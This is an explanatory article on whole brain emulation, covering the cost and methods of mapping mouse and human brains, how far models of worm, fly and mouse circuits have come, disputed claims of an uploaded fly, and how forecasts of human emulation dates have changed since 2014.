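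In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used a light microscope to trace neurons in swollen tissue from mouse cortex and hippocampus, with a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Their tracing software was the same kind used with electron microscopes, and its accuracy was similar. Their standard microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so one such instrument would need about 370 years for a mouse brain, compared with 80 to 100 years for one of the fastest electron microscopes. But light microscopes are much cheaper, and Payne expects faster ones to match electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost. Technicians can also label particular proteins in the swollen tissue, which supplies some of the chemical detail that electron microscopes miss.

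Protein labels can also make tracing easier. E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works, inserts genes that make each neuron produce its own random combination of protein tags, which serves as a barcode. If damage breaks an axon into two pieces, a program can match them by their barcodes instead of guessing from their shapes. Eighteen tags give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations, so about 270 of a mouse's neurons would share each one.

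The codes don't have to be unique to be useful, because confusion is most likely between neurons that touch. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a code of 25 tags in a human brain, which allows about 34 million combinations for 80 billion neurons. If a neuron connects to about 5,000 others, the chance that one of them has the same code is 5,000 divided by 34 million, or 0.015%. About 12 million neurons would then share a code with a neuron they connect to, which is close to the paper's figure of 10 million. This error rate compares well with that of current tracing.

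Getting the barcodes into the neurons is harder. Viruses carry the genes, and a recent one injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person would need gene treatment throughout the brain before death. The method can't help with brains that have already been preserved.

Payne predicted in December 2024 that barcodes and expansion would make it possible to map the whole mouse brain within five years at a hundredth of the projected cost. The prediction assumes that the volume of tissue and the variety of barcodes both grow about tenfold a year. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, suggest that a map once priced at $1 billion could soon cost closer to $30 million. These forecasts come from people seeking support for the technology, and E11 Bio's first demonstration covered only part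 of a mouse's hippocampus.

### From a mouse to a person

Schons estimates that a mouse map could take about five years and $100 million with these methods. Multiplying by 1,000 gives about $100 billion for the first human map, and tens of billions for later ones that reuse the microscopes. The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Software does nearly all the proofreading.
- Microscopes and storage cost what they do today.
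- Cost rises in step with the size of the brain, with no savings from mass production and no new difficulties.
- A human brain is 1,000 times as large as a mouse's.

The last of these is optimistic. Imaging and storage depend on volume, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, which raises the estimate to $240 billion. Elsewhere in the same article, Schons estimates that the first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If it cost $300 million, the human map would cost between $300 billion and $720 billion.

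The same scaling applies to the other mouse estimates. The table uses the ratio of volumes for imaging and for PATHFINDER, whose speed Schons gives per unit of volume, and the ratio of neurons for Wellcome's checking. The human figures are arithmetic on the mouse ones:

| Task | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging by electron microscope, Wellcome's cost | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
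| Imaging by electron microscope, machine time | 100 microscope-years | 240,000 microscope-years |
| Checking at Wellcome's 2023 rate | 100,000 person-years | 120 million person-years |
| Checking at PATHFINDER's reported rate | 3,700 person-years | 9 million person-years |

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reaches a similar total for checking by hand. It multiplies the 3.5 hours per neuron from the human fragment by the number of neurons in the whole brain, which gives about 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years.

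Even with PATHFINDER, the nine million person-years of checking would cost at least $600 billion at Wellcome's rates. Software would have to cut the remaining human work another sixtyfold to bring checking below $10 billion, a small part of Schons's estimate. A summary by Zanichelli and colleagues projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or about $86 billion for a human brain. However, the projection extends a trend from worms, flies and fish, and mammalian neurons cost far more to check.

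Nobody has prepared a whole human brain for this kind of scan, so money is not the only obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current methods work reliably on tissue about a millimetre thick, and that cutting a brain cleanly into slabs that thin becomes harder as the brain gets bigger. Sandberg and Bostrom had already suggested that a scan might lose the most data at the edges between pieces. One cutting method they described damaged strips up to 5 micrometres wide, equal to the thickness of 100 sections, and a long axon would cross such edges many times. With expansion, the gel may also swell unevenly, and no one has tried the method on anything close to a human brain.

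## Whether a scan can be turned into a working brain model

Even a scan that traced every neuron in a brain without a mistake would give only an exact picture of dead tissue. To turn it into a working model, researchers would also need to know how each neuron responds to incoming signals and how its connections change with experience. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected the modelling to need only "relatively business-as-usual development", and they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate brain. They were less sure that anyone could infer a neuron's function from its appearance, and thought this problem needed a research push.

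Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones, which run from the roundworm to a human, are a way to measure progress since then. Each milestone requires a model built from a scan of an individual. They counted a model assembled from general knowledge about a species as a lesser achievement. Eighteen years later, nobody has reached the roundworm milestone.

| Milestone | Animal | Wiring mapped | Most advanced models |
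|---|---|---|---|
| Simple organism | Roundworm, 300 neurons | All of it, since 1986 | 136 neurons, one behaviour |
| Invertebrate that learns | Fruit fly, 140,000 neurons | All of it, since 2024 | Whole brain of identical neurons, no learning |
| Small mammal | Mouse, 70 million neurons | 0.2% of the brain, mostly unchecked | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Large mammal | Macaque | No whole-brain map | Visual areas only, with simple neurons |
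| Human | 86 billion neurons | Less than a millionth of the brain | Right number of neurons, random connections |

### What a scan shows and what it leaves out

Electron microscope images show where each neuron runs, which neurons it connects to and how large each connection is. They also contain clues about chemistry. In the cortex, synapses with a thick, dense patch on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, making it more likely to fire, while those with a thin patch mostly inhibit it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the appearance of vesicles, the tiny packets in which a neuron stores its transmitters, revealed only the broad class of transmitter.

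Late-2000s estimates were too pessimistic about identifying neurotransmitters from brain scans. Nils Eckstein and colleagues, in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (2024), trained image-recognition software on fly synapses whose transmitters biologists already knew. The software picked the right one of six transmitters for 87% of individual synapses and 94% of neurons.

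The size of a synapse is informative too. For *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Simone Holler and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex affected each other, then imaged the synapses between them. The larger the synapse, the stronger it was, and the relationship was a straight line. A model needs more than this, however:

| What a model needs | What electron microscope images provide |
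|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Yes, after tracing |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | Usually |
| How strong the connection is | Partly, from its size |
| Which ion channels each stretch of membrane contains | No |
| Which hormones and modulators each neuron responds to | No |
| How connections change with experience | No |

Synapse size is an imperfect guide to strength because many synapses are "silent". They lack AMPA receptors, so they pass on no signal until stimulation activates them, yet they look the same as active synapses in the images. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that a scan might have to detect AMPA receptors as well.

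Ion channels are harder to infer. They determine whether a neuron fires steadily, in bursts or after a delay, and neurons of the same shape can behave differently. Studies of one type of cortical neuron disagreed on whether its shape was linked to its firing pattern. A database that Henry Markram built for modelling the cortex recorded 234 properties of a neuron's shape, 135 of its electrical behaviour and 51 of its genes, but a scan shows only those of its shape.

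Modellers can estimate a living neuron's channel densities by injecting currents, recording the response, and having a computer search for densities that would reproduce it. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that quite different sets of densities can give the same activity, which suggests that a modeller need not find the true values. The search must still be precise, because the good settings lie in separate regions and a mixture of two may be a bad one. It also needs the recording, which nobody can make from a dead brain.

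Modulators such as dopamine can switch a network from one pattern of firing to another without changing its wiring. A scan also can't show learning rules, because it captures one moment and learning takes time. Sandberg and Bostrom expected an emulation without synaptic change to be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories.

These gaps complicate the workshop's preference for levels 4 to 6. A level 4 model needs the sign and strength of each connection and a few numbers for each type of neuron, and images supply much of this. Levels 5 and 6 add ion channels and chemical concentrations, which make a model more realistic only if their values are known. Otherwise, modelers have to guess them.

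### The worm

The roundworm ought to be the easiest case. John White and colleagues' 1986 wiring diagram contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which join two neurons electrically. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that it does not describe any one worm, because White's team assembled it from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Later maps of single animals show that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between hermaphrodites of the same age.

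OpenWorm, an open community project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the whole worm, from ion channels to crawling. Its modellers could use either simple firing neurons or branched neurons with Hodgkin-Huxley equations. They had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they borrowed values from related channels in other organisms. In the version its developers described in 2018, signals went from the nervous system to the muscles but not back, so the simulated worm could not react to its surroundings. It could crawl but not follow a smell, seek a preferred temperature or learn.

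BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closes that loop. It models 136 of the 300 neurons at level 5, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. This is the best result so far for the first milestone, but Zhao's team had electrical recordings from only five neurons to check their models. They set the remaining parameters by grouping neurons with similar functions.

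They also had an optimisation program choose the properties of the synapses to make the network's activity resemble recordings from living worms. The program could ignore what biologists know about each neuron's transmitter and make a connection inhibitory when the real one is excitatory. The resulting network closely matches the recorded correlations between neurons, but other settings might match them just as well. The match is therefore weak evidence that the model works in the same way as the worm's nervous system, as an emulation must.

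Better recordings would narrow the choice. Researchers can engineer worms whose neurons glow when calcium rises inside them, as it does when they are active. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Atanas and colleagues filmed about 60 of these worms moving freely, for about 1,000 minutes in total. They recorded about 150 neurons in the head, half of the nervous system, 1.7 times a second.

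Recording alone cannot reveal which neuron drives which, so Francesco Randi and colleagues, in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), used light to activate one neuron at a time and watched how the others responded. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all the ordered pairs in the worm. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. Some neurons influenced each other without any direct connection. The team traced part of this to neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift between cells, and many of these effects were fast. The measured atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did.

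The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included any. This is direct evidence that wiring is not enough, and it seems to favour level 6, which tracks signalling chemicals. But a modeller could use a simpler level 4 model and add each influence measured in Randi's atlas as if it were an extra connection. This would not work for an animal that nobody had recorded, because an electron microscope scan would not reveal those influences.

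The worm may also make the problem look harder than it is. Many of its neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside the wiring. Sebastian Seung had already argued that the worm is hard to model for its size.

### The fly

Fruit flies gave a much more encouraging result. For *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the first complete map of an adult fly's brain into a level 4 model with more than 125,000 neurons. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little they added to the map. Every neuron received the same threshold, resting voltage and time constant. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i was:

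strength = W × Aᵢⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, negative if j is inhibitory. W is a single constant for the whole brain, which the team set by trial and error.

When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that real flies use to start feeding. Switching on touch-sensitive neurons activated the circuit for grooming the antennae. They then tested some of the model's new predictions on living flies and confirmed them. A model this crude could succeed only if the wiring contains most of the information needed to produce these reflexes.

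For *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the known connections among 64 types of neuron that help a fly see motion. They left the properties of the neurons and synapses unspecified, then used the methods that train artificial neural networks to find values that let the network detect motion in video. They did not fit the network to recordings of neurons, but its simulated neurons behaved much like those recorded in 26 earlier studies.

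This worked because Lappalainen's team knew what task the circuit performed. Nobody can specify the task that most of a brain performs, and a person's memories are not a task. The method also suits circuits in which each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, though most brains are wired this way.

Level 4 seems to be enough for reflexes and early vision in an insect. The neurons in Lappalainen's model did not fire spikes, which puts them closer to level 3. But insects are a favourable case. Mineault notes that fly brains are very alike from one fly to the next and that wiring drives their function, whereas learning shapes function much more in the cortex of mammals. Neither model learns, and Shiu's would not reflect any learning that strengthened a fly's synapses without changing their number.

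### Claims of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 the American start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reproduces the post by Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg. The company had used Shiu's brain model to control a simulated body. Andregg claimed 91% behavioural accuracy and said that the fly was conscious in a limited way.

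NTV's *Bilim insanları bir sinek beynini gerçekten bilgisayara yükledi mi?* (2026) describes a loop between a fly brain model and a simulated body. A physics program tracks the body's position, its speed and whether its feet touch the ground, and converts these into signals for the brain model. The model's output then moves the body. Alex Wissner-Gross, who works with Eon, stressed that nobody had trained the fly to walk.

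Independent scientists were unconvinced. Shahab Bakhtiari, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, told The Verge that Eon's blog post was not enough to validate its claims. Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard, had expected such a large claim to come with a detailed account of the method. According to Phonandroid, Eon had offered only that blog post and some posts on X as evidence. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İlk kez bir canlının beyni bilgisayara yüklendi* reports that the neuroscientist Dan Turner-Evans also objected that the result rested on the fly map published in 2024.

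The map covers the fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. Something other than the scanned wiring therefore had to turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements. According to NTV, the ingredients included Shiu's model, existing software for the fly's body, and research on how body parts coordinate.

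Eon's fly also falls short of the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation, because its neurons are all identical apart from their connections. Shiu is one of that report's five authors and, according to its summary, owns shares in Eon.

A newer map of a male fly includes the nerve cord. After its release, hobbyists posted videos of simulated fly brains playing Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault looked at the code he could find and judged that most of the demonstrations did not run from sensation to movement. The author of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged that the model had overlearned one track and did not work on others. Some programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the wiring, and others had let training alter the connections.

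Such a controller can make a body move well with any network underneath it, so we can learn little about the wiring from the movement. A fair test would be to replace the connectome with a scrambled one and check whether the fly performs worse. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that getting the full loop to work with an intact connectome is still a research problem.

Researchers are now working on that problem. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a simulated body whose controller has the fly's wiring built in. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) claims that a model produced behaviour without any training, using a female fly's wiring map and transmitters that software predicted from images. The result in *The cyborg fly* (2026) is more mixed. According to its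 subtitle, reflexes still work when the wiring drives artificial muscles, but coordinated movement requires substitute parts.

That division fits Shiu's results. A reflex can depend mainly on which neurons connect, while walking also depends on timing and feedback from the legs, so it is more sensitive to properties that the map leaves out. A better model of the body may also help. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) treats an accurate body model as a requirement separate from understanding the circuits.

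### Zebrafish and mouse cortex

A larval zebrafish has fewer neurons than a fly, but its neurons signal with spikes, as a mammal's do. It is transparent, and for about two weeks it breathes through its skin, so researchers can hold it still in gel and film its brain without paralysing it. They have recorded about 80% of the brain this way, the best coverage for any animal.

Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues, in *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior from a synaptic wiring diagram* (2024), mapped part of a zebrafish's brainstem and built a network directly from its wiring. The network's predictions of how neurons represent eye position statistically matched recordings from living fish. Other modellers have connected simulated fish brains to simulated bodies that swim along with moving scenery, as real larvae do. Zanichelli and colleagues say most zebrafish models are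 limited to particular circuits.

The eye-position circuit is an easy test of whether simple model neurons are enough, because it holds a steady signal and exact spike timing may matter little. Whole-brain films could not answer this question for harder cases. They usually capture 1 to 30 images a second, while some of the fish's motor neurons fire 40 to 50 spikes a second in bursts, so a level 4 model could match the film even if it got every spike time wrong.

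The most direct comparison of two levels is in *Systematic integration of structural and functional data into multi-scale models of mouse primary visual cortex* (2020), for which Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute modelled about 230,000 neurons. They built one version with branched, biophysically detailed neurons (level 5) and another with point neurons (level 4), and gave both the same connections. Both versions reproduced the spread of firing rates in living mice about equally well.

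Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed this kind of experiment to find out how much detail an emulation needs, and the result favours level 4. But Billeh's team tuned the networks to match recordings, and based the connections on statistics about cell types instead of tracing them in a particular mouse. A network can have the right spread of firing rates even if each neuron responds to the wrong things. The comparison suggests that branches and ion channels matter little for average activity, but it doesn't show whether they matter for what an individual mouse has learned.

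The MICrONS sample of mouse cortex includes a wiring map and recordings of the same neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired datasets exceptionally rare, and the images in them often lack the chemical detail a model needs.

### The shortage of recordings

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues argue in their summary that a lack of experimental data limits better models more than hardware or algorithms do. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once at single-neuron, single-spike resolution. Recordings also last only minutes or hours, and researchers usually have to hold the animal's head still, which limits what it can do. They can track only a small fraction of the hundreds of modulators in a brain.

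Progress has still been considerable. Since 2008 electrodes have gone from a few hundred neurons at once to several thousand, and calcium imaging in mice from a few thousand to about a million. Zanichelli and colleagues combine the number of neurons and the sampling rate into one measure:

recording rate = neurons recorded × samples per second

They count at most 200 samples a second, since faster sampling adds little. By this measure, recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008.

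A full recording of a mouse's 70 million neurons would need a rate of 14 billion. A million neurons at 30 images a second, the fast end for calcium imaging, give 30 million, about 470 times too few. If the pace since 2008 continued, closing the gap would take about 23 years. At the slower long-run rate in the summary, fivefold per decade since the 1980s, it would take about 38. (These projections are arithmetic on the published figures.)

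Neither projection is certain to hold, because physical limits may stop progress first. Light scatters in thick tissue, and electrodes displace the cells they are meant to measure. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. In people, doctors record single neurons only during medical treatment and in tiny areas.

They therefore propose to learn the link between structure and function in small animals. Researchers would record a worm, a fly or a young zebrafish, disturb its neurons one by one, then map the wiring and chemistry of the same individual. With enough animals, they could learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its appearance and molecules, and apply what they learned to mammals that nobody can record in full. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed the disturbance experiments for the whole worm,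 assuming they would take thousands of hours of work.

The plan depends on the rules carrying over between species. Sandberg and Bostrom cited an estimate of up to 10,000 types of neuron, and a human brain may contain types that no worm or fish has. Researchers would need at least some paired recordings and scans from mammals, ideally including human tissue removed during surgery.

### Whether machine learning can fill the gaps

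A possible reply is that nobody has to measure every parameter, because machine learning could infer the missing values from whatever activity researchers can record. This is plausible because, for both the fly's transmitters and its motion detectors, machine learning found something that people had not been able to read from the images.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) tested how well neural activity can be predicted from activity recordings alone. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, they pooled calcium recordings from 284 worms and trained several kinds of neural network on the first half of each recording to predict the second half. The networks forecast 20 to 30 steps ahead, each about 0.7 seconds long, before their predictions failed. More data reduced the error at a steady rate, and for the type of network that improved most reliably, each doubling of the data divided the error by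 about 1.57.

Extending the forecast from 20 steps to 180, about two minutes, would take roughly 8,400 worms. This figure is consistent with assuming that a forecast nine times as long requires an error nine times smaller. Reducing the error that much takes just under five doublings of the data, or about 30 times as much. If each worm were recorded for 16 minutes, as in Atanas's study, recording them all would take 2,240 hours, or about three months without a break, which is feasible for worms.

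But the networks contain no wiring, senses or behaviour. They predict what a typical worm's neurons will do next when nothing disturbs them, so they are simulations. A model can also forecast well with the wrong parameters, and its predictions may then fail once the animal learns something. Suppose neuron B's activity equals neuron A's activity multiplied by the strength of their connection and by B's excitability. A model with strength 2 and excitability 3 predicts the same activity as one with strength 6 and excitability 1, so recordings of A and B cannot distinguish them. If learning then adds 1 to the strength, the first model multiplies A's activity by 9 and the second by 7.

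Combining activity recordings with wiring data reduces this ambiguity. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar built an artificial "teacher" network and trained a "student" with the same connections to imitate it, without giving the student the properties of the teacher's neurons. The connections alone often left the student's activity poorly determined. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons was enough for the student to reproduce the activity of the rest.

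This is the best argument that machine learning could make emulation feasible, because nobody would have to record a whole brain. But it has only worked in full when the student had the exact strength of every connection and its neurons obeyed the same kind of equations as the teacher's. A real scan does not meet these conditions, because the strengths are estimates, some connections are silent, and neuropeptides act outside the wiring.

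For a human emulation, even a small subset of recordings would have to be made before the person died. Without them, software could only assign each neuron values typical of its type. Such a model might show species-typical behaviour, the roadmap's fourth level of success, but whether it kept the person's memories would depend on how accurately the scan captured individual synapse strengths.

The roadmap's idea of training an insect before scanning it would test this, and the fly maps now make the experiment possible to attempt. Researchers would teach a fly to avoid an odour, map its brain, and build a model without using any recordings from that fly. A model like Shiu's, which counts synapses but ignores their individual strengths, would probably fail the test.

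## How emulation dates have moved since 2014, and where AI now stands

The 2008 roadmap gave dates only for computing power, because nobody had a trend to extrapolate for scanning or neuroscience. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used guesses for both, simulated 100,000 random futures and recorded when a human emulation arrived in each. The median date was 2064. Later estimates range from the late 2040s to 2125. Meanwhile, AI has advanced much further than emulation without copying a brain.

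### Arrival as the latest of three dates

In each of Sandberg's futures, emulation arrives when the last of its three requirements is ready:

arrival = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

To find the hardware date, the program draws the necessary level of emulation from a bell curve. Sandberg followed the consensus at the Oxford workshop and centred the curve on detailed electrophysiology (level 5), with a spread of about one level. The level determines C, the computing power the emulation requires. The program also draws a budget B between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, so half of the budgets are below about $32 million.

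Computing power per dollar, M(t), follows an S-shaped curve that rises exponentially and then levels off as computers approach physical limits. For each future the program fits a new curve to a random sample of historical records. The hardware is ready in the year t when:

M(t) × B = C

If the curve levels off too low, that year never comes.

Sandberg assumed that at some point in the 30 years after 2014, researchers would move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. His model uses that date as the start for both scanning and neuroscience. Developing the scanner then takes a time drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years, roughly the pace of the Human Genome Project, and a standard deviation of 10 years. The program makes negative draws positive, which raises the average to nearly 12 years and puts the average scanning date at about 2041.

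Sandberg's estimate for neuroscience has a standard deviation of 30 years. He called neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, because researchers will learn which past projects it resembles only after they have solved much of the problem. He also assumed that a solution exists.

### What the model produced

Sandberg ran the model on two sets of historical computing records, then tried a version in which computing grows exponentially without ever levelling off:

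| Result | Main dataset | Alternative dataset | No levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if emulation ever arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrival dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | Negligible |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% | Nearly always |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% | Rarely |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% | Rarely |
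| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | Never happens |

The medians cover only the futures in which emulation arrives. When all futures are counted, emulation arrives by 2064 in only 40% of those in the main run, and the share passes half in the early 2070s. In the alternative run it never reaches half. Sandberg warned against treating the 20% chance of failure as a serious estimate, since it reflects only current guesses about the brain and current trends in computing.

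The alternative dataset is far more pessimistic about the long run. Its median computing power per dollar in 2100 is about a trillion times lower than the main dataset's, yet its median arrival date is five years earlier. This is partly because computing grows faster in its early decades, and partly because the median leaves out futures in which emulation never arrives. Where the brain needs a great deal of computing, emulation would have arrived late, and in many of those futures the alternative dataset's slower computing means it never does. Quoting 2059 without the 51% therefore makes the alternative dataset look more optimistic than the main one.

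The model also estimates the hardware overhang that results if neuroscience or scanning comes last. In the densest part of the distribution, $1 million buys fewer than 1,000 emulations when the first one arrives. In the most extreme quarter of these cases it buys several billion or more, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take such futures. If hardware comes last, electricity could be an obstacle, because some early emulations would use more power than the whole world was producing.

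Sandberg advised taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt" and described the model as "merely a convolution of given prior distributions, in this case the author's own guesses". A convolution combines several distributions into one, so the 100,000 futures show what Sandberg's guesses imply together but add no information about the brain. Anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how the date changes.

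### Updating the guesses

Computing is the input with the most new evidence. Performance per dollar has improved tenfold about every 6.9 years since 2008. If that continues, the model's middle budget of $32 million will buy enough computing for the corrected level 5 model in 2053, or in 2046 if 16-bit arithmetic is accurate enough. Level 6 would have to wait until 2080, or 2073 at low precision. Hardware would therefore seldom be the last requirement if level 5 is enough, but would often be if emulation needs level 6. (The recalculated dates here and below are arithmetic on figures already given.)

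Extending the same trend to 2100 gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ million operations per second per dollar. Sandberg's main dataset gave a median of 7.7 × 10²⁰ for that year, and the alternative gave 6.4 × 10⁸. The units differ slightly, but the extended trend falls roughly midway between the two medians on a logarithmic scale, so recent growth gives no reason to prefer either dataset.

His budget ceiling now looks low for computing in general, since AI companies have built data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Each tenfold increase in the budget brings the hardware date forward by about seven years. But nobody has offered an emulation project that much money, and the model has no budget limit for scanning, which could cost more than the computer.

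A spread of one level around level 5 was probably too narrow. The fruit fly results favour level 4 for reflexes, while the roundworm's neuropeptides point to level 6, or at least to signals that the wiring does not show. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* and found no agreement on which scale matters. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and their strengths, but a majority also thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. A wider spread would raise both the estimated chance of early emulation and the chance that computers never become powerful enough.

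The starting date has the clearest update, because 12 of the 30 years in its range have passed and no industrial effort to scan a human brain has begun. The closest effort is the American programme to prepare for a complete map of the mouse brain. If the start is equally likely in each remaining year, its average date moves from 2029 to 2035, and the average date for scanning moves from 2041 to about 2047. The neuroscience date also moves six years later.

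Developing the scanner in ten years still seems possible, but only with a great deal of money. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates what it would take to scan one human brain in a year by swelling the tissue and imaging it with light microscopes. The project would need about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that does not yet exist, $1 billion to $2 billion for their components, and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers.

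Twelve years without a roundworm emulation is well within the 30-year spread of the neuroscience guess. But the model does not require researchers to emulate a worm before a human. If they must, the neuroscience date can't come before the worm's, which the surveyed neuroscientists put at about 2045. Together these changes would probably move Sandberg's median later by some years, but they would not move it by decades unless emulation needs a level deeper than 5.

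### Newer dates and their conditions

Schons gives the earliest recent estimate. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. His latest date for a human emulation is therefore near the end of the century. Costs could be ten times higher.

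That price is hard to reconcile with his estimate, elsewhere in the article, that a first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices. The whole emulation could cost tens of billions only if scanning became several times cheaper. Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because developers will have to combine data from many brains to get enough. On the roadmap's scale, it would be a species-generic emulation, two steps short of a copy of a particular person's mind.

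The surveyed neuroscientists had a stricter standard. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation as a digital brain that replicates the original's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell its behavioural responses from the original's. They asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that one would exist:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
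| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Each figure is the median answer. Respondents chose from a fixed list of dates that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so the human date is approximate. Only 12% of the invited memory specialists and 7% of the other invited neuroscientists responded. The invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, so people can't have responded because they had strong opinions on emulation.

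The neuroscientists expected human emulation 60 years after mouse emulation. Schons expects a gap of roughly 10 to 15 years, and the roadmap's computing trends gave 11 to 19. A short gap makes sense if a method that works on a mouse needs only more microscopes and processors to work on a person. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not systematically analyse respondents' written comments, but the 60-year gap suggests that many neuroscientists expect the human brain to pose scientific problems of its own.

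The neuroscientists also gave far lower odds than Sandberg's model. In the model's main run, 60% of all futures contain a human emulation by 2080, whereas the median neuroscientist gave a 10% chance by 2075. Only about one in ten put the chance that anyone would ever emulate a human brain below 10%.

In the same survey, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation built from a perfectly preserved brain, plus recordings from other members of the species, could in theory reproduce the original's long-term memories. Recordings from the same animal before its death raised the chance to 62%. If the respondents are right, Schons's plan to pool data from many brains will make it harder to preserve a person's memories.

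Forecasting websites give dates in between. As of October 2025, the 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) collectively estimated November 2073. On a related question, 41 of them estimated that the first emulation would cost $7,620 per hour of its experience, with a range of $138 to $381,000.

Randal Koene, who contributed to the 2008 roadmap, prefers to set limits on the date. In *Where We Go From Here* (2019), he wrote that he would be extremely surprised if anyone emulated a human brain within 20 years and equally surprised if nobody did within 100, assuming that infrastructure, the economy and science continue as they have. He also asked colleagues how they would build a working model if, by 2030 or so, researchers could digitise whole brains, perhaps those of fruit flies. Researchers published a map of a fruit fly's brain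 in 2024 but are still working on the model.

| Source | Made in | Human emulation | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2014 | Median 2064 | One real-time emulation, if emulation is possible |
| Koene | 2019 | Between 2039 and 2119 | A mind with particular memories |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | Median 2125 | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original's |
| Metaculus | 2025 | November 2073 | A full human brain |
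| Schons | 2026 | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A convincing generic brain |

Estimates have not moved steadily in either direction since 2014, and the one with the strictest definition of emulation gives the latest date. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* is less specific. It puts human emulation "a few decades away" and reports that scientists now think it will happen eventually. The survey suggests that many neuroscientists would agree that it will happen, but not that it is a few decades away.

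### People and money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Adding people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software brings the total to no more than about 5,000. They argue that one person joining or leaving a field this small can change its course.

The funding estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) is less reliable. It puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, spread across many small academic grants. One American programme, the BRAIN Initiative, had a larger budget than that in some years, so the estimate must either define basic neuroscience narrowly or be too low.

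According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the programme's budget has since dropped from $680 million to $402 million in 2024, then by another $81 million in 2025, leaving it with less than half of what it had two years earlier. Sandberg suggested in 2014 that the progress of such large neuroscience projects should inform his guess about when industrial scanning would start, so the cuts are a reason to expect a later date.

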